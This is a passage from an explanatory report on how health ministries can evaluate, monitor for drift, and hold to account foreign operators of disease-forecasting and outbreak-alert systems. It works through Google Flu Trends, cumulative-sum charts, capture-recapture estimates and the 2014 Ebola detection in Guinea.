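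The June 2026 projection was equally alarming, but the epidemic continued, and WHO described transmission in early December as high and sustained. The response would have needed access to areas with armed conflict, which a projection could not provide.

Self-defeating predictions make it hard to hold an operator to account, because the operator can defend any projection that turns out too high as a warning that worked. This defence is sometimes true, so a ministry needs evidence that the operator cannot supply afterwards. If the warning worked, the decline should have come after the action that supposedly caused it, and the projection should have been more accurate in districts where little changed. The operator should also state in advance which result would count against the model, such as fewer than 10,000 infections when fewer than 30% of patients are in isolation.

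A reassuring prediction can also prove wrong because people act on it. If officials had believed the preprint's containment scenario in August and sent contact tracers home, cases would have exceeded the scenario's projection by even more.

This problem affects short-range forecasts much less. Ebola symptoms appear about nine days after infection on average, so many of the people who will fall ill in the next week are already infected, and the ministry cannot change that after reading the forecast. Short-range forecasts are therefore the fairest test of an operator's skill, even if the ministry mainly wants long-range scenarios. If an operator's two-week forecasts are poor, the ministry has little reason to trust its six-month ones.

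### Open forecasting challenges

In a forecasting challenge, many teams predict the same numbers by the same deadline, and the organisers score all the forecasts with the same rule. A ministry that receives forecasts from three operators, each with its own success figures, often can't compare those figures because they cover different weeks and places and use different definitions of a case. A challenge removes those differences without requiring any team to reveal its code.

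Even a single public question can prevent later disputes about what forecasters meant if its wording fixes the source and the date. Metaculus' *How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026) asked how many deaths in Ituri Africa CDC would report by 31 May. The community forecast of 34 participants was 187, and the answer was 301. One question is too few to judge anyone's skill.

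Most organised challenges have dealt with seasonal diseases, because a challenge takes time to set up and needs a steady supply of outcomes. An exception was the Ebola Forecasting Challenge of 2015. It began in June, when the epidemic had ended in most places, so the organisers used simulated outbreaks. Its main lessons, according to Funk and colleagues, were that combining the teams' forecasts gave better results than any single model, and that forecasts improved with more accurate data and with details from situation reports and individual patients. The ministry holds those details, so it can expect better forecasts from every operator if it shares them.

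Two linked Brazilian projects have run dengue forecasting challenges since 2024: InfoDengue, a surveillance service, and Mosqlimate, a platform for climate and health data. Teams, including some from abroad, use the same Brazilian data to forecast weekly dengue cases by state for the coming season. The organisers, who are based in Brazil, choose the targets and scores and keep the archive of forecasts, so a foreign team can't hide the years when its forecasts were poor.

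Seasonal dengue suits a forecasting challenge because every state produces a case count each week. But a single season is limited evidence, since neighbouring states tend to have mild and severe years together, and a team can come first by luck. Organisers should so publish results for several seasons and include the simple baseline among the entries.

A company that sells forecasts may decline to enter a forecasting challenge, although a ministry or funder could make entry a condition of the contract. Teams may skip difficult weeks, which the organisers can partly correct by comparing each pair of teams only on the weeks both covered. Forecasts are scored against reported cases, so a team that is good at predicting laboratory delays may beat one that understands transmission better. Rare events such as a new Ebola outbreak produce too few outcomes to rank the teams.

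A ministry without the money for a national platform could run a smaller one by email. Every Monday the data manager would send all operators the same dated file of counts, and by Wednesday each operator would return a median and a few prediction intervals for the next two weeks in each province. The data manager would add the baseline forecast, store everything and calculate the weighted interval scores once the counts had stopped changing. Operators could submit scenario projections to the same archive, each with its condition and the name of the person at the ministry who would measure that condition.

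## Drift: how a working model stops working

An archive of scored forecasts shows how accurate a model has been, but its next forecasts will be as accurate only if conditions stay roughly the same. Drift is a change after deployment that makes a model less accurate, whether in its inputs, case reporting, the disease or the software. A drifting model still produces normal-looking output every week, so a ministry may take months to notice.

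### Where drift comes from

Suppose a foreign university forecasts a country's dengue cases from rainfall and internet searches about fever. The inputs may change. In the wettest year on record, for example, the model has to extrapolate beyond the rainfall in the data used to build it.

The relation between inputs and disease may also change while the inputs look normal. If piped water becomes unreliable and households start storing it in open tanks, mosquitoes will breed in dry months too, and there will be more dengue for the same rainfall. Government action can have a similar effect. *SL-BiLEM* (2026) describes how new restrictions change people's behaviour, so that earlier patterns stop holding just when officials most need a forecast. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026), which uses Thai disease data from 1980 to 2021, reports that general-purpose forecasting models often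 fail to adapt quickly after a policy change.

The reporting system may change, for instance because laboratories run out of test kits or the ministry adopts a new case definition. The counts used to judge the model then change even though infections have not. The operator may also change the software by refitting the model, moving an alert threshold or switching to another language model to process news reports. The ministry will see only that the outputs look different.

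Machine-learning researchers use slightly different categories. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs while the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, and concept drift as a change in that relationship while the inputs stay the same. A drop in reporting looks like concept drift to an evaluator because the same rainfall now goes with fewer recorded cases, even though dengue itself has not changed.

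| What changed | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Wettest year on record | Values outside the range used to build the model |
| Relation of inputs to disease | Open water tanks | Growing errors while inputs and testing look normal |
| Reporting | Shortage of test kits | Fewer tests, or fewer clinics sending reports |
| Software | New model version | Different output from the same old inputs |
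| The disease | A new type of dengue virus arrives | Field investigation and laboratory tests |

### When the disease has changed and the model is right

The last row of the table is the hard case. If a new type of dengue virus reaches a district where nobody is immune, searches about fever will triple and so will the forecast. Dolin and colleagues call this label shift, meaning that more people are ill but ill people still look the same in the data. Surveillance models are meant to detect such changes, but a check on the inputs would flag the searches as abnormal, and a cautious operator might filter them out, assuming a media scare had caused them.

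When the inputs are unusual, small forecast errors mean the model is still working, while growing errors mean something is wrong with the model or the counts. But the ministry can't calculate the errors until the counts arrive, so until then it has to treat the unusual output as an alert and send someone to check it.

A new disease can also make a correct model look wrong. If a model had warned of Ebola in Ituri in early May 2026, the warning would have looked like a false alarm because samples tested in Bunia came back negative. The test cartridge used there could not detect Bundibugyo virus. An operator who then raised the model's alert threshold would have made the model less sensitive even though its warning was correct.

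### A fall in reporting that looks like a fall in disease

Suppose 1,000 people catch a disease every week and the ministry's reporting fraction is 40%, so the official count is 400. Over four weeks, clinics run short of test kits and the fraction drops to 20%. The official count falls to 200, although 1,000 people still catch the disease every week.

An operator abroad who receives only the counts would conclude that the epidemic had halved in a month, a decline of about 16% a week. If patients typically infect others about a week after being infected, that decline implies that each patient infects 0.84 others on average, which is too few to sustain the epidemic. The true average is 1, so the epidemic is holding steady. The operator might credit a recent spraying campaign with the decline, and the ministry might then end the campaign.

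Suppose a shortage of test kits cuts reported cases from 400 to 200 while infections stay the same. A model that uses only past counts will forecast a further decline. A model that uses internet searches will keep predicting 400, because people are still ill and still searching, and its operator will find that its predictions are now 100% too high. Refitting it to the recent counts would halve its estimates and remove the apparent errors, but the model would then underestimate infections as much as the reports do. When the kits arrive and the count returns to 400, it would look as if a new outbreak had begun.

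An operator needs the ministry's test numbers, which would probably show whether a fall in reported cases came from less disease or less testing. If 800 tests gave 400 positives before the shortage and 400 tests gave 200 positives after it, half of the tests were positive both times, which points to a fall in testing. If the disease had halved while clinics kept testing 800 people, only about a quarter would be positive. This check can fail, because clinics with few kits may save them for the sickest patients, which raises the share of positive tests. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that a measured signal may shift because of changes in surveillance or people's behaviour, with no change in transmission.

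### Google Flu Trends in the United States

Google Flu Trends is the best-documented case of drift because the United States had weekly official figures to compare it with. It estimated the share of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. Google's software chose the 45 search queries, out of 50 million candidates, that had most closely followed the CDC's figures. With so many candidates, some were bound to match by coincidence or because they also peaked in winter. Google's engineers noticed searches about high school basketball among the matches and removed them by hand.

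Swine flu reached the United States in April 2009, five months after the launch, and the flu model largely missed it. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, calculated how far visits for flu-like illness rose above their normal level that spring. Google's estimate of the rise was about 3% of the rise in CDC's data. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for the state peaked at 1.4%.

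Google and CDC staff published their own evaluation, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), which traced the failure to the choice of queries. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and about their symptoms, made up 48% of the search volume in the model. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than the number of doctor visits would have predicted, while searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures closely. The virus also arrived in spring, and people may use different words for a fever in May than in January. In the terms above, a change in the disease altered the relation between searches and disease.

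For that first wave, Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29, while the figure from Olson and colleagues works out at about 0.95. The most likely reason for the difference is that Cook and colleagues started a month earlier and, because of intense media coverage, left out two weeks around the start of May that included the national peak. Most importantly for a health official, the estimate barely rose, which neither correlation would have shown.

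Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 queries, most of them about flu symptoms. Cook and colleagues report that the new version had a correlation of 0.945 with CDC's data for the first wave, in spring 2009. Because the model had been built on data from that wave, the correlation shows a good fit but is weak evidence that the model would have detected the pandemic. Google also replaced the old estimates on its website with the new model's retrospective ones, so a visitor in 2010 would have seen a curve that followed the first wave well across the country. Olson and colleagues could document the original model's miss because they had downloaded its estimates in August 2009.

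The new model tracked national flu activity fairly well for two years and then began to overestimate it. From 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, its estimate was above CDC's in 100 of 108 weeks. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimate peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, compared with 6.1% in CDC's data. It also put the start of the season eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late. Other accounts put the overestimate at more than 140%, probably because they compare the two series in the same week, and CDC's figure had fallen by the time Google's peaked. The correlation between the two series that season was still about 0.95.

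Google blamed news coverage for the high estimates from its Flu Trends model. In January 2013 New York State declared a public health emergency over flu, and healthy people searched for symptoms. Duclos (2019), in *Algorithmic futures*, describes a vicious circle in which journalists reported Google's alarming chart, prompting more searches, which raised the estimate.

Critics argued in 2014 that a media scare could not explain two years of errors, and that the model had not overestimated flu during earlier scares. They pointed to changes in the search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, which could lead someone who typed "flu" to search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it said it was listing possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Searches about treating flu and distinguishing it from a cold correlated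 with the model's errors.

The long overestimate started two months after the first of these changes, which supports the critics, but the evidence is a correlation. Google never published the model's queries, which Olson and colleagues say made it difficult to identify the reasons for the failures. Both explanations could be right, since changes to the search engine could have raised the estimates for two years and the news coverage could have produced the extreme peak of 2013. If the critics are right, the flu model drifted because other engineers at Google were improving the search engine. Any model that depends on another company's platform can drift in this way even if its own code doesn't change.

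Google could have noticed the drift sooner. Stefansen (2014), a Google engineer, wrote in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* that the company ran each model through the season without using CDC data, then evaluated it at the end. Stefansen also wrote that Google retrained the model once a year, but *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* lists only three US revisions, in 2009, August 2013 and August 2014. If that list is complete, the 2009 model ran unchanged for four winters.

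The 2014 revision finally used CDC's figures as the season progressed, but it was not much better than its predecessors. On 20 August 2015 Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it would stop running its own website and give the search data to Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and CDC. Google gave no reason. Users in other countries also lost the live estimates, including those in Latin America where the model's accuracy had varied widely.

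### Could it have been repaired?

A 2014 critique of Google Flu Trends showed that a model using only the CDC's older figures and the time of year had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Google's model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. Google's errors were also predictable. One overestimate was usually followed by another the next week, so recent errors could have been used to adjust the next estimate.

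Later work supports the argument. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* corrected each weekly estimate using the CDC figures and Google estimates from the previous three weeks, as available at the time. This cut the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* refitted its model constantly and found that adding Google's data to past flu levels reduced errors by 16% to 53%. The essay *Bring back Google Flu Trends* concludes that public health gave up a useful tool because its early failures had become famous.

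In 2012–13, the worst season, the average squared error of Google's estimates was about 33 times that of CDC's own first, incomplete figures. If the 80% cut in error applies to that average, the corrected estimates still had nearly seven times the squared error of the figures they were meant to improve on. The researchers also designed these corrections after the failure, when they knew what had gone wrong.

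The repair also depends on prompt, stable official counts. In the United States, thousands of clinics reported every week. In a country where reporting has just fallen from 40% to 20%, correcting the model with recent counts would introduce the reporting error into it. In countries without official flu tracking, where Stefansen suggested the service could be especially helpful, nobody could have made the correction or seen that it was needed.

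### Checking the inputs and the intervals

The operator can first check whether the inputs still resemble those used to build the model, which requires no case counts. They save a reference sample of each input and regularly compare recent values with it. A common comparison is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 20% of weeks in the reference years had less than 10 mm of rain and 50% of recent weeks did, the gap at 10 mm is 0.30.

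Whether a gap of 0.30 is a warning depends on the amount of data. With 12 recent weeks and the same 12 weeks from each of four earlier years, the gap has to reach about 0.44 before it is unlikely to be due to chance (at the usual 5% level). With a full year on each side, about 0.27 is enough. Both thresholds assume independent observations, but one wet week tends to follow another, so the true thresholds should be higher. Comparing the same season in each year matters even more, because otherwise every rainy season would look like drift.

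This test can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and disease. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, demonstrated the problem using a model that predicts which technology workers have sought mental health treatment, based on their survey answers. They simulated new respondents over 20 steps, gradually weakening the link between illness that interferes with work and seeking treatment, and left the other inputs alone. The share of the model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%.

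None of the input monitors gave a reliable warning. One raised an alert at 14 of the 21 points checked, starting when the change was still tiny. Lafrance and colleagues attribute these alerts to chance, because the monitor was checking 22 inputs at once. The simulation was designed to leave the inputs unchanged, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how often they do. A ministry should still not accept stable inputs as evidence that a model is accurate.

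The second method is to track interval coverage over a moving window. With 80% intervals and a 20-week window, about 16 of the 20 weekly counts should fall inside their intervals. A well-calibrated model would have 12 or fewer inside only about 3% of the time, so 12 is a reasonable threshold for asking questions. Some alarms will be false, because checking every week creates many chances for coverage to fall that low by chance.

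Coverage, meaning how often a model's prediction intervals contain the true value, can show problems that average error misses. *EPI-SST* (2026) tested several flu models on the 2019–20 season, which COVID-19 disrupted. At most confidence levels, the existing models' intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. The paper's own model had an average error only 3% smaller than the best of the others, but a calibration error 79% smaller, or 57% smaller when averaged over three training runs. Two models can therefore make similarly accurate central forecasts in an abnormal season while one of them gives far too narrow a range.

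### The cumulative-sum chart

Coverage measures only whether each count fell inside the interval, so it does not detect a run of moderate errors in the same direction. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds those errors up. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) credits the method to Page (1954) and adapts it to check whether a model's probabilities are still accurate, using only the predictions and the outcomes.

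To set up a chart for a weekly forecast, the data manager first calculates the average and the standard deviation of the model's errors during the silent run, when the model was working. Each new error is then standardised by subtracting that average and dividing by that standard deviation, so that an error of 1 is as large as a typical error. Here a positive error means that the count was higher than the forecast. The chart starts at zero, and every week the data manager updates the running total:

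New total = old total + standardised error − allowance, or zero if the result is negative

The allowance, usually 0.5, keeps small, ordinary errors from accumulating. The chart signals when the total passes a limit, here 4. Suppose the standardised errors over six weeks are 0.2, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.5.

| Week of forecast | Standardised error | Error minus 0.5 | Running total | Week known if the laboratory takes four weeks |
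|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 9 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.9 (signal) | 10 |

If laboratory results arrive without delay, the chart signals in week 6, although no single error has reached 2, a common threshold for calling an observation unusual. If results take four weeks, the latest error available in week 6 is from week 2, and the total is 0.6. The data manager cannot calculate the week 6 error until week 10, when the chart signals. By then, the ministry has received four more forecasts from a model that was already failing.

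This chart detects forecasts that are too low. A second chart with the signs reversed detects forecasts that are too high, as Google's were from 2011. If those estimates had exceeded CDC's figures by one standard deviation every week, its total would have risen by 0.5 a week and passed 4 in the ninth week. CDC's figures came out one to two weeks late, so Google could have had a signal by November 2011, more than a year before the flu peak that made the failure widely known.

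A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4, a pair of charts on a properly working model gives a false alarm about once in 168 weeks, if the errors are independent and normally distributed. A ministry running the charts for 20 provinces would get about six false alarms a year, and more in practice because forecast errors tend to persist from week to week.

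*KAISEN* (2026) measured the trade-off between detecting changes and avoiding false alarms for models that predict patients' risk of 16 diseases. Each of its 48 test runs included an artificial change. With a limit of 4 standard deviations, the chart detected 41 of the 48 changes but gave at least one false alarm in 11 runs. With a limit of 8, it detected 38 changes and gave false alarms in 3 runs, but the median detection delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods. A ministry with few analysts may prefer the higher limit, since staff who have investigated several false alarms tend to ignore the next one.

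A signal means that the errors have changed, but the model may not be at fault. In the test kit example, a chart on the search-based model would signal an overestimate even though the model estimated infections correctly. The first step after any signal should therefore be to check whether testing or reporting changed.

### When outcomes are late or missing

Late outcomes slow all error-based methods. In a simulation, Lafrance and colleagues ran a detector that compared the model's accuracy with its starting level. It first gave an alarm at step 6 when outcomes were immediate, and at step 10 when they were a week late. When they were a month late, it gave none, partly because the simulation covered only about 34 days and the detector had reached only the second step by the end. A real service would run long enough to give an alarm eventually, but people would act on the model's output in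 the meantime.

The right waiting time differs between countries. Memon and colleagues compared early and final counts of flu-like illness in several Latin American countries and found that counts settled quickly in some countries and took much longer in others. A ministry with slow revisions could run two charts, one using settled counts and the other comparing the first published count with the first count expected from the forecast. If first counts have usually been 60% of the final ones, a forecast of 100 cases implies a first count of 60. The second chart is quicker but noisier, and it will also signal when clinics start reporting faster or slower.

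A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for the one the ministry wants. For a dengue forecast, it could be the number of fever patients or hospital admissions. Dolin and colleagues recommend surrogates where true outcomes are scarce but warn that they are noisy and may become less reliable over time. They also recommend choosing cases to test so that each test is as informative as possible. For a ministry, the simplest version is to test a random sample regularly, whatever the model predicts. If a few clinics tested 50 randomly chosen fever patients a week, they would have 200 results after four weeks. If 10% were positive, the true share would probably be between 6% and 14%. That range is too wide to detect small changes but just narrow enough to show whether a halving of the official count was real.

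Some drift can be detected without outcome data. The operator can run a fixed set of old inputs through each new version of the software, and any difference in the output must come from the software. For alerts about rare outbreaks, a ministry may have only a handful of outcomes a year, too few to chart, but it can count the alerts. Boston University's BEACON published about 42 reports a week in its first year. If that fell to 15 a week for a month, the cause might be a quiet month or a broken news feed, and someone should check which.

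Most recent work on drift in health deals with models that make predictions about individual patients. In the simulation by Lafrance and colleagues, 300 new observations arrived every day, whereas a national dengue forecast produces one outcome a week for each province. Ministries and operators should therefore not assume that a method from hospital software will work on 52 data points a year. Monitoring is uncommon even for clinical products. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Alzyood lists model drift among the threats that low- and middle-income countries should address before and during the use of AI in infection surveillance.

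### What a ministry should require

The operator should keep using the version numbers that the ministry asked for during the silent run, and assign a new one whenever the code, settings, threshold or list of data sources changes. If the model refits itself every week, the operator should store each week's weights. It should never do what Google did in 2009 and replace past outputs with those of a new version. It should save a new version's estimates for earlier years in a separate, clearly labelled file.

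The operator should notify the ministry of changes before they take effect, giving the reason and the results of the test on old inputs. For a planned change, the operator can run both versions for two months, which gives the ministry about eight weekly comparisons and time to adjust its thresholds. An urgent repair can't wait that long, but the operator can still give notice the same day. The operator should also report changes it did not make, such as a search company altering its product or a news site closing. If it doesn't know about such changes, it should list the outside services the model depends on so that the ministry can judge the risk.

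The ministry should likewise tell the operator about changes in its own system. A new case definition, a strike, a laboratory closure or a merged database can look like drift to an operator abroad. A short message with the date of the change would have prevented most of the mistaken conclusions in the test-kit example.

A fallback rule states in advance when the ministry will stop relying on the model and what it will use instead. For a weekly dengue forecast, the rule could read as follows:

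- If either chart signals, or if 12 or fewer of the last 20 intervals contained the count, provinces use last week's count as the forecast from the following Monday.
- The same applies if the version number changes without notice, or if no usable counts have arrived for eight weeks.
- The ministry's data manager checks testing and reporting first, and the operator then has four weeks to explain the errors.
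- The model returns after eight weeks of silent running in which it does better than last week's count.

The clause about missing counts matters most in provinces with slow laboratories, where the charts would stay flat because there would be no counts to add up.

Last week's count is a poor fallback if reporting has failed, since in the test-kit example it would have shown the same false decline. The rule therefore needs a separate condition for ending a response. Before a province stops spraying or closes a treatment ward because reported cases are falling, an epidemiologist should confirm that the number of tests has not fallen too.

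## Which failures the operator, the ministry and outsiders can each detect

A fallback rule helps only if somebody notices that the model has failed. An operator may not learn for years that its model missed an outbreak, and a ministry may be able to measure how wrong a forecast is but not know why. In several documented cases, people outside both organisations noticed the failure first.

### Six failures and the evidence for each

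The table below shows which of four parties can detect each of six failures. "Yes" means the party normally holds the evidence it needs to detect the failure. An independent evaluator here is a university, laboratory or agency that neither runs the model nor works for the operator or the ministry.

| Failure | Operator | Ministry | International body | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
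| Missed outbreak | No. Needs the national list of outbreaks | Partly. Has that list, but needs an archive of the alerts it received | Partly. Knows only outbreaks that countries or the press reported | No. Needs both lists |
| False alarm | No. Needs field and laboratory findings | Yes, if it investigated and knows what its test can detect | Partly. Has the country's reply, if it asked for one | No. Needs the alert log and the test results |
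| Biased forecast | Partly. Has inputs and versions, but needs settled counts and test numbers | Partly. Can measure the error, but needs inputs and version history to explain it | Partly. Can compare errors in neighbouring countries | Partly. Can score published forecasts, but needs the code to explain the errors |
| Silent software change | Yes. Has the code history | No. Needs version numbers, or old inputs run through the new software | No, unless it runs the model | No, unless someone saved old outputs |
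| Wrong reference data | No. Needs to know which tests clinics used, and on whom | Yes, but must repeat tests and audit its own records | Partly. Can ask for tests at a second laboratory | Partly. Can retest samples if the ministry provides them |
| Alert ignored | Partly. Knows that nobody replied | Yes, if staff log what they did with each alert | Partly. Has its own requests and the replies | No. Needs the log, or interviews with staff |

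An unresolved alert, like BEACON's from Beni, fits none of these rows until somebody settles it.

If a foreign system sent 30 alerts about a country last year and all of them proved right, the operator's log would look the same whether the country had 30 outbreaks or 300, because missed outbreaks leave no entry. Finding the missed outbreaks requires a list compiled independently of the system, and the ministry's register is often the only one.

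A biased forecast is easier to notice than to diagnose. If dengue forecasts for three provinces have been 40% too high since March, the ministry can check that clinics tested as many patients as before. But it can't tell whether a weather service changed its rainfall estimates, the operator refitted the model, or an engineer entered the wrong population for those provinces. Each fault needs a different repair, and normally only the operator can test the system on old inputs to identify a software fault.

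### Estimating the outbreaks that both lists missed

A ministry and an operator could use a method called capture-recapture on two lists of outbreaks to estimate how many occurred in total. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use it with two lists of cases.

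Suppose the foreign system lists 30 real events in a year, the national register lists 40, and 12 are on both. The register therefore contains 12 of the 30 events that the foreign system found, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all the events that occurred, its 40 entries imply a total of 100. The general formula is:

Total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both

The two lists together contain 58 different events (30 + 40 − 12), so about 42 occurred that neither party recorded. The foreign system's detection rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%.

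Neither party can calculate any of this alone, because the operator knows only its 30 events and the ministry only its 40. Exchanging annual totals wouldn't help, since the estimate depends on how many events appear on both lists, and someone has to match them event by event to find out. If all 30 of the operator's events were on the ministry's register, the estimated total would be 40, but if only three were, it would be 400.

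With so few matches, the estimate is rough. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. It gives 97 events for the example, with a 95% range of about 65 to 129 by the usual approximation. A survey in rural India, *Validity of a Surveillance System for Childhood Injuries in a Rural Block*, found two matches between a list of three injuries and a list of 61. The estimate was 91 injuries, of which both lists had missed 29. The estimate would have been 183 with one match fewer and 61 with one more.

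The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. For outbreaks this is usually false, because an outbreak in a place with a clinic, a road and a radio station is more likely to appear on both. If another 60 outbreaks occurred in districts with none of these and neither party heard of them, the counts of 30, 40 and 12 would not change. The estimate would still be 100, although the true total would be 160. Fighting can quickly cause both lists to miss the same outbreaks, because surveillance teams and journalists leave the same places at the same time.

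Operators that read the news also take some of their events from the ministry's own announcements, which further links the two lists. If six of the 12 matches entered the foreign list that way, the operator found only 24 events independently, six of which are on the register. The estimated total then rises to 160 (24 × 40 ÷ 6), and the foreign system's estimated detection rate falls from 30% to 15%.

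A third list can help measure such links. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, a review of methods, cites advice to use at least three sources for this reason. *Capture–Recapture Method for Estimating Annual Incidence of Imported Dengue, France, 2007–2010* used three connected surveillance systems and first calculated how much more likely a case in one was to appear in another. For outbreaks, a third list could come from a network of mission hospitals or a medical charity. Estimates based on the three lists would still miss any district that none of them covers.

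Other mistakes can raise or lower the estimate. If six of the operator's 30 events were false alarms, the correct total would be 80 (24 × 40 ÷ 12). If someone missed two matches because of a misspelled place name, the estimate would rise to 120 (30 × 40 ÷ 10). The two parties should therefore agree in advance what counts as the same event, for example the same disease in the same district with first cases less than three weeks apart.

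Matching patients raises a privacy problem because it relies on personal details. The French team compared dates of birth, sex and postcodes. *No one data source captures all*, a study of maternal deaths in Indonesia, matched women by their own names, their husbands' names and their addresses. Matching outbreaks mostly avoids this problem because it requires only the disease, the district and the dates, though a ministry may still be reluctant to share records of outbreaks it never announced.

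### HealthMap and Guinea in 2014

*US bots flagged Ebola before outbreak announced* (Associated Press, 2014) reported that HealthMap, the Boston system that now supplies BEACON, flagged a "mystery hemorrhagic fever" in Guinea nine days before WHO announced the Ebola epidemic. *Here's how researchers in Boston spotted the Ebola outbreak* (The World, 2016) reported that HealthMap registered eight deaths on 14 March 2014 and published an alert on 19 March, after local media reported 23 deaths. WHO announced the epidemic on 23 March.

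*Early Warning for Epidemic Outbreaks*, by the GDELT Project, a rival news-monitoring service, traced the 14 March signal to the Guinean government. On 13 March Sakoba Keita, the health ministry's head of disease prevention, had announced the unknown fever and the departure of a medical team on state television. Xinhua's French-language service reported the announcement the same day. According to Leetaru (2014), *Why Big Data Missed the Early Warning Signs of Ebola*, the Xinhua article also said that the government had already notified WHO.

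Leetaru created GDELT, a rival to HealthMap, and had a reason to play down HealthMap's achievement, but independent sources support the dates. WHO's *Origins of the 2014 Ebola epidemic* (2015) dates the ministry's first alert to 13 March and says that WHO's African office opened a file on a suspected Lassa fever event that day. *Emergence of Zaire Ebola Virus Disease in Guinea* (Baize, Pannetier and colleagues, 2014) reports that hospitals had alerted the ministry on 10 March.

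GDELT's claim to have beaten HealthMap by a day is weaker, because it compares when GDELT collected the Xinhua article with when HealthMap produced its first signal. GDELT's formal alert came on 20 March, a day after HealthMap's, and GDELT could not yet translate all its French material.

| Compared with | Date in 2014 | HealthMap's first signal, 14 March |
|---|---|---|
| WHO's public announcement | 23 March | 9 days earlier |
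| Laboratory finding of an Ebola-type virus | 21 March | 7 days earlier |
| The ministry's television announcement | 13 March | 1 day later |
| Hospitals' alert to the ministry | 10 March | 4 days later |
| A village health post's alert | 24 January | 49 days later |

HealthMap co-founder Clark Freifeld told Lever (2014), in *Big data becomes tool in Ebola battle*, that official agencies tend to be more cautious, so their public communication lags. This fits what happened in Guinea, where HealthMap warned people outside the country several days before WHO did, about an outbreak Guinea had already detected. The World suggested that WHO might have known of the outbreak because of HealthMap, but the dates make that unlikely.

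The head of the health post in Meliandou, the village where the epidemic began, raised the January alert by reporting five cases of severe diarrhoea that killed quickly. Local officials suspected cholera. A second team, which included the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), also suspected cholera after seeing bacteria under the microscope. On 1 February an infected man carried the virus to the capital. HealthMap's staff had no access to the district's records, so they could not have learned from their own that they were missing an outbreak.

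Baize and colleagues reconstructed the earlier cases from hospital documents and interviews with families. They date the first known death to 6 December 2013, but WHO gives 28 December for what appears to be the same child. An evaluator's measurement of detection delay from the first death would therefore differ by three weeks depending on the source.

Public information about the outbreak may have been online 15 days before HealthMap's first signal. In *Cell Phones as an Anticipatory Technology*, Erikson (2018), an anthropologist then living in Freetown, Sierra Leone, recalls reading on 27 February about a strange haemorrhagic fever that resembled Ebola. If that is right, HealthMap either did not collect the information or filtered it out. Only HealthMap could check which, because its algorithm is not public.

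Erikson also describes an ignored alert that no operator could have seen. Officials in Sierra Leone's health ministry talked about Ebola from the first week of March 2014 and began planning a response. WHO and the aid organisations in Freetown reacted so little that the officials' concern faded, until deaths rose in early summer. Her evidence comes from living there and from a project that conducted more than 70 interviews about health data. WHO's Pierre Formenty remembers the period differently, saying in Infection Control Today's *Ebola Diaries* (2015) that Sierra Leone and Liberia received Guinea's findings in real time and joined all the teleconferences. Both accounts could be true, since a government can receive information without the local aid community acting on it.

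Milinovich, Soares Magalhães and Hu favour developing digital surveillance, but write in *Role of big data in the early detection of Ebola* (2015) that whether it could have brought earlier detection "remains moot". Leetaru reports that the US intelligence research agency that helped fund HealthMap cited the nine days as evidence that its programme worked. The agency had compared HealthMap with WHO's public announcement, the latest of the five dates in the table.

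### Metabiota in Sierra Leone

Metabiota, a San Francisco company that tracks emerging epidemics, had worked in Sierra Leone since 2009, according to KQED's *San Francisco-Based Metabiota Bungled Ebola Response, AP Finds*. In 2014 the government and WHO asked it to help monitor Ebola. It tested samples in a government laboratory in Kenema that it shared with Tulane University, wrote daily reports for the government, and lent staff to the health ministry. Metabiota helped produce the reference data and told officials what the trend was, although it was a contractor rather than the operator of a foreign model.

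The complaints became public in 2016 through an Associated Press investigation based on internal WHO emails and interviews, reproduced in CBS News' *Investigation*. In mid-July 2014 Gary Kobinger, of Canada's public health agency, rechecked some of the laboratory's work. He found discrepancies in four of eight tests, and up to five people wrongly diagnosed with Ebola, including an MSF worker. If the eight were a random sample, the true share of discrepancies could be between about 16% and 84%. It could be lower if Kobinger chose doubtful results to recheck. Eight retests were still enough to show that the laboratory's results needed a full check.

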